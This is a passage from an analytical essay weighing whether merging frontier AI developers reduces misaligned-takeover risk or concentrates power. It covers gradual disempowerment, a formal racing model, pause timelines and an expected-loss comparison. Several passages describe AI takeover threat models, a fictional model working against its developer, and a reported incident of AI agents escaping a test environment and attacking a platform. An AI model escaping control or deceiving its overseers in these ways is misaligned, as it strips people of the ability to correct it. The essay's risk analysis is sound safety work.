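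For a slow takeoff, the first two rows seem more plausible than the third. Rising costs could easily reduce the number of developers, but there is no strong reason to think they would leave only one. A company that pulled ahead would probably need years to become dominant, and a government could use that time to break it up or make it share its models. A merger would therefore cause most of the concentration between developers but much less of the concentration inside them, since executives could gain control of large AI workforces with or without a merger.

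## Gradual disempowerment with one developer and with several

In gradual disempowerment, people could lose power without any small group gaining it. Companies, governments and AI systems would keep working, but nobody would be directing them on people's behalf. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. A merger of AI developers could slow the process or speed it up, depending on who is pressuring whom to hand work over to AI.

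### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these systems can't function without people. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, a share that has barely moved in over a century, and companies have a reason to make the things workers spend their wages on. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money by default stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

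States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and AI could end that dependence. Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it harmed humans.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to make up for losses in another system only shifts the burden onto the state. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it for money, just when it had less need of them. Meanwhile, companies that had grown rich from AI could spend more on lobbying and advertising. None of this requires a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Each company that automates may be acting sensibly, and each AI may be doing what its owner asked.

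Gradual disempowerment could leave people comfortable, perhaps more so than now, but deciding less and less of what happens. In a more severe case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities. Early signs could also be misleading. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Workers might therefore feel the least need to defend their position shortly before they lose it.

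The idea has several forerunners. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a slow catastrophe in which society uses AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure and neglects more important ones that aren't. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, organisation or AI system causes it. In later work that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch and Stuart Russell describe a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because it is faster. Eventually, the companies as a group no longer need human workers or customers. Critch has estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement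 that nobody has the data to check.

### What a merger could change for better or worse

The companies in a production web could all rent their AI from the same developer, so the scenario doesn't require several developers. Competition among developers could still make things worse, because they want to release models early, keep people using them and avoid regulation that would cost them future profits.

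In his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson criticises the argument and then tries to build its most convincing version. In that version, companies sell AI that is subtly more addictive and flattering each year, and developers stop supporting truthful AI on topics where it makes them look bad. A single project could offer a model that gives unwelcome answers without losing users to a more flattering competitor. It could also delay products such as AI companions until people had learned to recognise the risks.

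A single developer might not choose to make its models truthful. A monopoly still earns more if people use its products more, and a project close to the government may prefer models that present the government's decisions in a good light. With several developers, people who want a truthful model have some chance of finding a company that will sell them one, even if most customers don't care.

Losing that choice would also weaken a remedy that both sides of the debate favour. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, and Davidson thinks giving everyone a delegate could solve many problems of overseeing an automated state. Suppose a citizen uses a delegate to contest a tax decision. If one project supplies both the delegate and the tax office's AI, the citizen has to trust that the project hasn't made the delegate a little less persistent against the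 government that owns or pays the project. With two suppliers, the citizen could at least ask the other for a second opinion.

A merger could also change how the state gets its money. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with a rentier state, which gets much of its income from a resource such as oil and relatively little from taxing its citizens. Because such a state hardly taxes people, they take less part in politics. It can also use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state that could tax AI would likewise have less reason to educate its people or to listen to them.

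Most of this would happen without a merger, since AI would replace taxpayers' work however many companies developed it. A merger would mainly affect who gets the profits. When developers compete on price, much of the gain from cheap AI goes to the businesses that use it and to their customers. The government then has to raise revenue from many separate firms, whose owners have their own money and lawyers. A single project can charge more and keep much of the gain, which makes it more like a national oil company. Whoever controlled the project would then control a large part of the state's income.

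Kulveit and colleagues use oil states as an illustration, but the comparison may overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably in part because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. That suggests a merger would be less dangerous if the rules for sharing its income were in place first. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so even the most autocratic depends on some of its people, while a state that used AI for both jobs might not.

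Davidson suggests giving people an income of their own so that they don't depend on yearly payments from the state. The government would use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. The plan works better with many companies to invest in. If one project earned most of the profits from AI, everyone's income would depend on its dividend, and whoever ran the project could cut the dividend.

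### Competition among the users of AI

Most of the incentives to replace people that Kulveit and colleagues describe act on the companies, governments and individuals who use AI. The argument that a merger would relieve the pressure to replace people depends on that pressure coming from developers.

| Incentive to use more AI | Who it acts on | What a merger of developers would change |
|---|---|---|
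| AI does the work faster and more cheaply than staff | Companies in every industry | Little, unless the project raises prices or limits sales |
| Rival states are automating their armies and economies | Governments | Nothing within a purely American merger |
| AI officials cost less and don't challenge orders | Governments | Little, and the project may be keen to supply them |
| AI offers patience, affection and entertainment | Individuals | Something, if the project decides which products others can build on its models |
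| More sales and less regulation mean higher profits | Developers | A good deal, since the developers no longer compete for sales |

A hypothetical example shows why the first of these matters so much. Two insurance companies each take in $100 million a year and spend $95 million, of which $40 million pays the people who handle claims. One company replaces those people with AI for $10 million, so its costs fall to $65 million. It can cut its prices by 20% and still triple its profit from $5 million to $15 million. If the other company matches the price cut but keeps its staff, it loses $15 million. It has to automate or close, whether the two companies buy their AI from one developer or from two.

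A monopoly could charge more. If it charged $30 million for the same work, the first insurer could cut its prices by only 8% and still earn $7 million, but its rival would lose $3 million by matching the cut. The pressure to automate disappears only if the AI costs as much as the staff. High prices would therefore save some jobs where AI is slightly cheaper than people, but would only slow the change elsewhere. Protecting workers this way would also bring the project an extra $20 million a year from each insurer that automated, making the state more like an oil state.

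The project could instead restrict what its customers do. It might refuse to let its AI reject an insurance claim, dismiss an employee or command a weapon unless a person approved the decision. Such conditions would help because they would bind competing insurers equally, so none would lose business to a rival by keeping people involved. A single supplier could enforce them more easily than five competing ones, each of which would be tempted to relax its conditions to win customers.

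Restrictions on automation concentrate less power in the project's managers when a published rule applies to every customer than when the managers decide case by case who may automate. Managers with that discretion can favour one insurer over another. They can also give the army abilities that no court or newspaper can get, which makes a coup easier.

A legislature could impose the same rules without a merger. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI may own and taxing the revenue it generates. Such laws could apply to the insurers directly, whichever developer they used. A merger would give a regulator only one supplier to watch, so it might need to inspect fewer of that supplier's customers, but this advantage is small compared with the power the project would gain.

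Either approach would face competition from abroad. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more profit a restriction costs, the more people will try to evade it. An insurer that couldn't get what it wanted from an American project might use a Chinese model instead, since a model seven months behind the frontier could probably handle insurance claims well. To prevent this, the government would have to ban such models, and even then American exporters would compete with foreign companies that used them. Armies face the same problem, with more dangerous consequences. No American general will keep human pilots to preserve human influence if China's unmanned aircraft are better. An international project could restrain competition among its members, but not their competition with anyone outside it.

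### Whether well-aligned AI would prevent it

Kulveit and colleagues claim that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough, and *Position*, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, keeps that claim. Much of the criticism is about this claim. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved and every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

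Davidson first argues that people without wages can still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. Those owners would still decide what gets made, including which films, news and ideas find an audience. AI could invest for them and warn them about harmful trends. He accepts that this would make income very unequal, because few people own much capital, but argues that it would not take power away from humans altogether.

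He also asks how presidents and chief executives could lose control. If alignment is solved, they can ask a truthful superintelligent adviser where events are heading. Because there are only a few leading states and AI companies, he expects that their leaders can agree on limits once they see the danger, with AI helping them negotiate.

Kulveit replied in the comments that these answers put too much trust in formal ownership. Property rights last only as long as the state enforces them, so capital income makes people more dependent on the state. People can also keep formal power after losing real influence. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the monarchy has lost almost all of its once large say in how to raise and spend them. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the institution that uses it, and thinks leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them.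 He also thinks that whoever produces most of a culture can shape what its consumers want, even if the consumers have all the money.

Another reader objected to the royal example because people noticed English kings losing their power. One king was executed, another was deposed, and later ones gave up power partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. That looks more like an AI takeover than gradual disempowerment. The reader granted that persuasion also played a part, because kings and aristocrats read writers who argued for giving the people more power, and some came to agree. AI that produced most of what people read could have a similar influence.

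Neither side has much evidence, but their disagreement clearly matters for consolidation. If Davidson is right that a few leaders could coordinate, a merger would help because fewer of them would have to agree. To describe a case where everyone loses power, he had to imagine about 20 frontier developers in several rival blocs, with hundreds of companies adapting the developers' models. He doubts that case partly because he expects power to be more concentrated. So consolidation would protect best against the outcome he considers least likely, in which all humans, including those in charge, lose control.

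A merger offers much less to people who don't own or control AI. Davidson finds the argument about gradual disempowerment far more convincing when it describes most people losing influence while the owners and rulers of AI keep theirs. Leaders who could easily agree to protect their own position would have no strong reason to protect anyone else's, and ordinary people would have fewer rival companies or officials to turn to after a merger. Someone who fears that humanity as a whole will lose control could therefore favour a merger because it puts fewer people in charge, while someone who fears for ordinary citizens could oppose it for the same reason.

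The same split appears in the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, where one commenter argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would help whoever had the authority to make corrections. If a merged project kept that authority for its board, workers and voters would still have no means of changing what the AI did, even if it were perfectly corrigible.

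Davidson's other main objection is that a gradual process gives people time to see what is going wrong and respond, perhaps with the help of much better AI, so he thinks most of the work can wait. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI researchers could spend years on the problem in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by the time people want to respond, they may have lost the means to do so. Strikes have no force once employers don't need the strikers, and AI used to keep order could predict and prevent protests.

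They seem right about ordinary people, and Davidson seems right about leaders. A government with a competent AI adviser could change course quite late if it wanted to. Citizens have to secure their position while the state still needs them. During that time they could also insist on conditions for a merger, such as a share in the merged developer or a legal right to use its best models. If they wait until AI has replaced most work, they will have little to bargain with.

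The process might also be interrupted before it reaches that stage. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead to riots, bank failures or a change of government long before AI had made people unnecessary. A new government could halt a single project more easily than it could halt the work of five companies. But a government that already relied on the project for most of its income would find it very costly to stop, and might use the project's AI against the people demanding a halt.

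## What consolidation does for safety at each speed

A merger's benefits would need to justify the power it concentrates. According to premise 1, merging gives developers more time for safety work than they would have as competitors. Supporters also hope it would reduce the number of separate risks taken with dangerous models and better protect model weights. Takeoff speed affects each of these benefits differently, and developers could get some of them without merging.

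### Fewer separate gambles

Any developer with a powerful new model has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a model that then escapes human control. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them does so. A merged project with the same error rate would make one decision and run a 10% risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer can determine the outcome for everyone.

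The example overstates the benefit of merging. Developers train their models in similar ways, so they may all miss the same flaw, in which case a merger changes nothing. The merged project could also end up run by the least cautious of the five management teams.

This benefit may even be smaller in a fast takeoff. If the first developer to reach the dangerous stage settles the outcome within weeks, the other four never take that risk. In a slow takeoff, all five developers go through that stage, although people also have more time to recover from a mistake.

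### A model of teams that cut corners

A more common argument for merging is that competitors skimp on safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, and it chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

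A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest case, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is

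1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, and 0 otherwise.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. With K = en − e + 1, a team of capability x chooses s = x/K, up to a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is then

1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ < K

Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ K.

If all capabilities are public, only the margin between the best two teams matters. The best team wins, but it can afford a safety level of only its margin divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake. This gives a probability of disaster of

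1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ e.

Because the model subtracts s from c, µ measures how far apart skill can put the teams, relative to the delay from full precautions. If full precautions delay a team by six months, µ = 1 means that skill alone can put the teams up to six months apart, and µ = 5 means up to two and a half years. The table uses these formulas, with e = 0.5, to compare six teams with two. Going from six to two roughly corresponds to merging five American developers while one Chinese competitor remains.

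| What each team knows | µ = 1, six teams | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 5, six teams | µ = 5, two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 76% | 56% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 72% | 42% | 25% | 10% |

Extra teams usually make disaster more likely, so merging helps. The exception is in the middle row at µ = 5, where only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against five others than against one. That case seems far from the present one, because µ is probably around 1 or below if developers are only weeks or months apart and full precautions take months.

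The model does not include time, but takeoff speed plausibly affects e, which measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. If a fast takeoff gives the winner a decisive advantage, losing is almost as bad as a disaster for the other teams, so e is high. In a slow takeoff, the runner-up still has customers and some influence, so e is lower. With e = 0.1, µ = 1 and teams that know only their own capability, going from six teams to two reduces the risk of disaster only from 43% to 39%. At e = 0.5, the same consolidation reduces it by 20 percentage points. This supports the view that consolidation improves safety more in a fast takeoff.

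However, a merger can raise enmity. An American national project and a Chinese one may fear each other's success more than two Californian companies do. If e rises from 0.5 to 1 when the number of teams falls from six to two, the risk falls only from 76% to 67%, less than half the reduction there would be if e stayed at 0.5.

The percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, any team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts the delay, and a merged team is no more capable than its members were. Merging all the teams would reduce the risk to zero, but only because the model leaves out every cause of disaster except competition.

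### Weeks of spare time or months

A leader's spare time is how long it can stop without losing first place. Suppose the leading American developer is three weeks ahead of the next American one and seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. It can stop for three weeks on its own, but if the American developers merge, their combined project can stop for up to seven months.

That extra time is worth more if AI is progressing fast. The table is based on the illustrative assumption that the dangerous stage covers two years of progress at the normal rate.

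| Speed of AI progress | Dangerous stage without a stop | With a three-week stop | With a seven-month stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 12 months | 12.7 months | 19 months |
| 10 times normal | 2.4 months | 3.1 months | 9.4 months |
| 30 times normal | 24 days | 45 days | 7.8 months |

Merging adds a little over six months in every row. That makes the available time about 1.5 times as long at twice the normal speed, three times as long at 10 times the normal speed, and five times as long at 30 times. The first few months of safety work probably also achieve more than the fourteenth or fifteenth, since researchers can deal with the most obvious problems first. And at twice the normal speed, legislators and regulators already have a year to act during the dangerous stage, even without merging.

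The value of a stop depends on when it happens. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, seven months would be useful but too short.

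The merged project can count on seven months only if the Chinese developers stay that far behind. If public tools speed everyone up tenfold and the capability gap stays fixed, the Chinese developers can cover those seven months of progress in about three weeks, so merging gains less than three weeks.

But the American lead could also last longer than expected. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. They follow by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that already work and buying similar training data more cheaply. If American developers held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would go about that long without new ones to learn from. Limits on American computing power or automated research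 would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

The ChinaTalk analysis, which isn't about a merger, concludes that the US could slow its own developers by regulation without necessarily needing an agreement with China. If so, any American arrangement that stops the companies from overtaking one another could use the seven months.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, shows how a merger could provide extra time. In the better of its two endings, the leading American company finds signs that its best model is working against it, and a small committee of company leaders and officials decides to slow down. The president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the other American developers' computing power to the leader. The company then shuts down the suspicious model, returns to weaker ones, and uses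 them to develop successors whose reasoning people can follow.

The extra computing power helps the company stay ahead of China while it does this work, so the ending illustrates the argument for consolidation in a fast takeoff. It also illustrates the drawback, since the committee's members end up controlling superintelligent AI. The plan works only because the company notices the problem in time, which a merger doesn't guarantee.

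The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since proposed a very different plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, require more transparency from developers and spread power across more companies and countries. A Lawfare podcast describes the US and China becoming highly transparent about AI research so that neither has to race. The plan is meant to gain many years, far more than any merged project could get from a lead of a few months.

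### Protecting the weights

A developer's lead is of little use if someone steals its best model. In their Forethought note on a single Western project, Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to make theft harder. The merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for security than any of its members had, and probably the strongest protection the US government can provide. But some weak points, such as employees and buildings, increase with size, so a project much bigger than the separate companies combined could offer attackers more ways in.

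A merged project would also be a more tempting target. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger might provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them earlier, before the project's defences were in place. They think a merger is more likely to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill for a difficult operation and would have an even stronger motive to attempt one.

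Security takes time to build, so a merger may help more in a fast takeoff, when a government might be able to secure one project but not five. In a slow takeoff, the government could set high security standards for every developer, and the companies could earn enough from AI to pay for them. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several projects, though they note that they aren't security experts. But combining five companies' staff, code and data centres in the middle of a fast takeoff would take months and could expose the model weights during that time.

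### How a merger could use up the time it buys

The merged project benefits from a seven-month lead only if it keeps the lead and then chooses to use it for safety. Bureaucracy could shrink the lead. Suppose the companies merge two years before takeoff, and the project progresses 20% more slowly than they would have separately. If China's progress stays the same, the project loses almost five of its seven months before the dangerous stage begins. Pooling computing power, by contrast, speeds the project up. Davidson and Hadshar point out that going faster early on can reduce racing, because a bigger lead leaves more time to go slowly later.

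China could also respond by speeding up its own development or trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, because they see no secrecy or technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. They worry that American talk of a race could start one, and a national merger would alarm China much more than talk.

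In a slow takeoff, China would have years to build chips and merge its own developers. In a fast takeoff, it would have less time to do so but more reason to take drastic action. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, but they think the danger would be greater if the state could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

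The project might not pause even if it keeps its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the US "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the government would want to use the lead this way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Davidson and Hadshar add that if the US merges its developers to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment may become politically harder, even though there is more time to do so. Teams inside the project could also race one another.

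A merger would also end any competition on safety. Besides exposing one another's faults, rivals have a reason to publish safety research that makes them seem responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. Anthropic has long described its strategy as a "race to the top" of this kind. Amodei still supports the idea, but now thinks the risks also require slowing the growth of capabilities.

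Companies sometimes pause training without a merger. In July 2026, around 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning training (training in which a model learns from rewards) and slowed its other development. This is good evidence that a company can pause after a public failure, but weaker evidence that it would do so for a danger only its own staff knew about.

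Overall, Davidson and Hadshar guess that a merger wouldn't significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They expect more intense competition with China and think regulation could handle much of the racing between Western companies. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do, so they think a merger has less risk to reduce. They say they could be wrong if regulation proves ineffective, or if China has too few chips to speed up much.

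### Attempts to slow down together in 2026

Competing developers could get the same spare time by agreeing to stop together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in late July by employees of the leading companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but it doesn't commit anyone to using them. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

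In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did.

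Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also supported the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would give others more time to prepare, but it wouldn't slow a software intelligence explosion inside a company.

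Amodei also wants democracies to keep a lead over China "as large as possible", partly through stricter chip controls, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A larger lead could lengthen the spare time that American developers share, whether or not they merge. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposed slowing down because he didn't want to risk the American lead.

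The voluntary White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These could improve safety inside each company, but they don't limit how fast any company develops AI.

Much of the later argument was about whether the companies are allowed to agree on limits. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss limits. Holland & Knight says existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection, so Congress may need to pass a new one. By the end of November, the companies also faced objections from the Federal Trade Commission chairman and the consumer lawsuit mentioned earlier.

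Critics also doubt the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would keep out new competitors and protect companies like Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which makes Accenture financially dependent on the company it evaluates. A merger would protect the existing developers at least as well, so this is a reason to design the rules carefully rather than to merge.

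### What an agreement could replace

A merger's main advantage over an agreement is that its members can't secretly defect. If one company ignores a joint pause and evaluators take four weeks to discover and report it, the company gains about two months of normal progress when AI is advancing at twice the normal speed, nine months at 10 times, and more than two years at 30 times. So an agreement that works in a slow takeoff could fail in a fast one unless evaluators can detect violations within days.

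The kind of information they share matters too. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. This suggests that evaluators should confirm that every company has taken the agreed precautions without revealing exactly how close the companies are to each other. The finding doesn't count against embedded evaluators, because the model doesn't let teams make and verify safety promises.

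Regulation could achieve much of what a merger is meant to achieve. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring a central body's approval before any developer trains a significantly more capable model. If this rule applied to all five companies, none would fall behind the others by waiting, and all could use the lead over China. IFP, an American think tank, also proposes pacing automated AI research through government policy, and notes that AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Amodei considers regulating all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow them down, according to The American Conservative.

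In a slow takeoff, a government would have time to set up a regulator and correct its mistakes, so a merger would add little safety beyond what regulation could provide. In a fast takeoff, a single project that is already running could stop more quickly and reliably than five companies waiting for a regulator. If neither a single project nor a regulator exists when takeoff begins, the companies probably couldn't merge in time either, since that would require five boards or a government to act within weeks.

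## When the two threat models agree about consolidation and when they differ

A merger of AI developers may make a misaligned takeover less likely, but it may also leave a few people with decisive power. To weigh one effect against the other, count a misaligned takeover as a loss of 1 and a future that avoids both dangers as a loss of 0. Then

expected loss = M + (1 − M) × C × w

where M is the chance of a misaligned takeover, C is the chance that a few people hold decisive power if there is no such takeover, and w is the harm of that outcome relative to a takeover.

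### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. Setting w to 0.5 counts rule by a few people as half as bad as an AI takeover.

| Takeoff | Developers | M | C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Several | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Fast | One | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Slow | Several | 0.10 | 0.15 | about 0.17 |
| Slow | One | 0.07 | 0.60 | about 0.35 |

As the consolidation argument predicts, merging lowers the expected loss in the fast takeoff (by 0.02) and raises it in the slow one (by 0.18).

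The gain in the fast takeoff is small partly because preventing a misaligned takeover leaves more futures in which people can seize power instead. In 100 fast takeoffs, the merger prevents ten misaligned takeovers, but nine of those ten futures end with a few people in control, which does half as much harm. The benefit is therefore equivalent to preventing 5.5 takeovers outright. Another 70 takeoffs would have avoided a misaligned takeover even without the merger. Merging adds seven cases of concentrated power among them, which do as much harm as 3.5 takeovers, so the net benefit is equivalent to preventing two takeovers.

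Small changes in the estimates would erase that advantage. In the fast takeoff, the merger is worthwhile only if C without a merger is above about 0.74. Someone who thinks the leading company would end up with decisive power 70% of the time, rather than 80%, should oppose the merger even if they accept all the other numbers. The merger also has to lower M from 0.30 to below about 0.24 to be worthwhile.

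The conclusion for slow takeoff is much more robust. Even a merger that eliminated the risk of misaligned takeover would leave an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.17 for separate developers. Without any further reduction in M, C would have to fall from 0.60 to about 0.21 for the merged project to break even.

Nobody deciding today knows how fast takeoff will be. With these numbers, merging is better on average only if a fast takeoff is at least 90% likely. If the merger cut M to 0.10 in the fast case, doubling the original benefit, the threshold would still be about 71%. Even with research fully automated, only about 60% of the runs in Davidson and Houlden's simulation compressed more than three years of AI progress into one year.

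### Assumptions that change the verdict

People who mainly fear a fast, misaligned takeover will look at the fast rows of the example, and people who mainly fear gradual disempowerment will look at the slow rows. The two groups can agree about consolidation while disagreeing about speed if both sets of rows lead to the same choice. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result. A minus sign means merging reduces the expected loss.

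| Assumption | Effect of merging, fast takeoff | Effect of merging, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| Rules often stop the leader gaining decisive power (fast C without a merger is 0.40) | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| The merged project has working checks (its C is 0.50 fast, 0.25 slow) | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Merging doesn't lower M | +0.04 | +0.20 |
| Competition between developers costs people their influence in half of the slow futures that avoid both other dangers, and merging stops this | −0.02 | −0.01 |
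| Rule by a few is a twentieth as bad as takeover (w = 0.05) | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Rule by a few is as bad as takeover (w = 1) | +0.06 | +0.39 |

The verdict for a fast takeoff assumes that the leader's advantage would become decisive even without a merger. If oversight, access rules and forced sales could often prevent that, both camps should oppose merging. If nothing could prevent it, C is high with or without a merger, and merging matters mostly through its effect on M. One reader who replied to Davidson and Hadshar went further, arguing that if there is little distance between human-level and superhuman AI, the number of projects close to the goal hardly matters, only the quality of the one that arrives first.

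Estimates of C also depend on what counts as decisive. Davidson tends to mean control of more than 99% of economic output, with the ability to keep it indefinitely. Someone who uses that standard will assign a lower C to every row than someone who thinks it is enough for a company to be able to ignore its government.

**Who controls the merged project.** Of the changes in the table that favour merging, better checks help most in the fast takeoff. If they bring the merged project's C to 0.50 in a fast takeoff and 0.25 in a slow one, merging is the better choice once a fast takeoff is at least about 9% likely, rather than 90%. But this unfairly compares a well-governed merger with badly governed companies. If the same competent government could also lower C for separate developers, to 0.40 in a fast takeoff and 0.10 in a slow one, the threshold would be about 51%, and higher still if its rules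 also made those developers safer.

A coalition is one way to get a lower C, though its membership matters. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army. In the countries most likely to join an international AGI project, 31% did. Forethought uses this to argue for a coalition of democracies rather than a project that every country governs. It also wants to fix each member's share of the votes in advance, because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise multiply its population to take control.

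Another design keeps several AIs inside a coordinated coalition. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note credits Yoshua Bengio with a version in which members train their AIs at the same time, each on its own computing cluster. This could remove much of the pressure to race without giving one group of managers the only frontier model. In the formula, M would fall nearly as much as in a full merger, and C would rise less.

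The case for merging rests on the extra time that a project without close rivals could spend on safety. If the project uses its lead for something else, or China catches up, M stays the same. Both camps should then oppose the merger, since it would increase concentration without lowering M.

More developers also mean more attempts to solve alignment. In the discussion under the note, one author responds to the "one bad apple" argument, that a single careless developer can ruin things for everyone, by suggesting that a single good developer could save everyone. That developer might find a working alignment method and share it, or produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training creates power-seeking AI. The author would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

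That comparison assumes the two successful projects can protect the world from the other three. The reader in the exchange doubts this, because attacking people is easier than defending them and companies rarely share valuable research with competitors. The author partly agrees, but thinks the good developer's help should outweigh the bad one's harm at current levels of AI ability and for the next few years. This could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. On that view, merging is a bad idea now but may become a good one later.

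Another reader thinks a merger would lower M by making the project slow and bureaucratic. The reader cites fusion research, where supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, won most government funding for about half a century. The reader believes this stopped researchers from finding better designs. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, in which case the difficulty of fusion caused the centralisation, not the reverse. The analogy is weak evidence about AI companies, but it points to a real disagreement about M. If slowness is a safety measure, a merger's inefficiency is a benefit. One of the note's authors considers that position reasonable but doesn't favour slowing everything down, because bureaucracy would also hamper safety work.

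**Whether slow harm comes from competition or control.** The formula leaves out futures in which ordinary people lose their influence but no small group gains it. In the slow example, about 77% of futures with several developers avoid both a misaligned takeover and decisive power for a few people, compared with 37% of futures with one developer. Suppose that people could still gradually lose their influence in the futures that avoid both, and that this is as bad as rule by a few.

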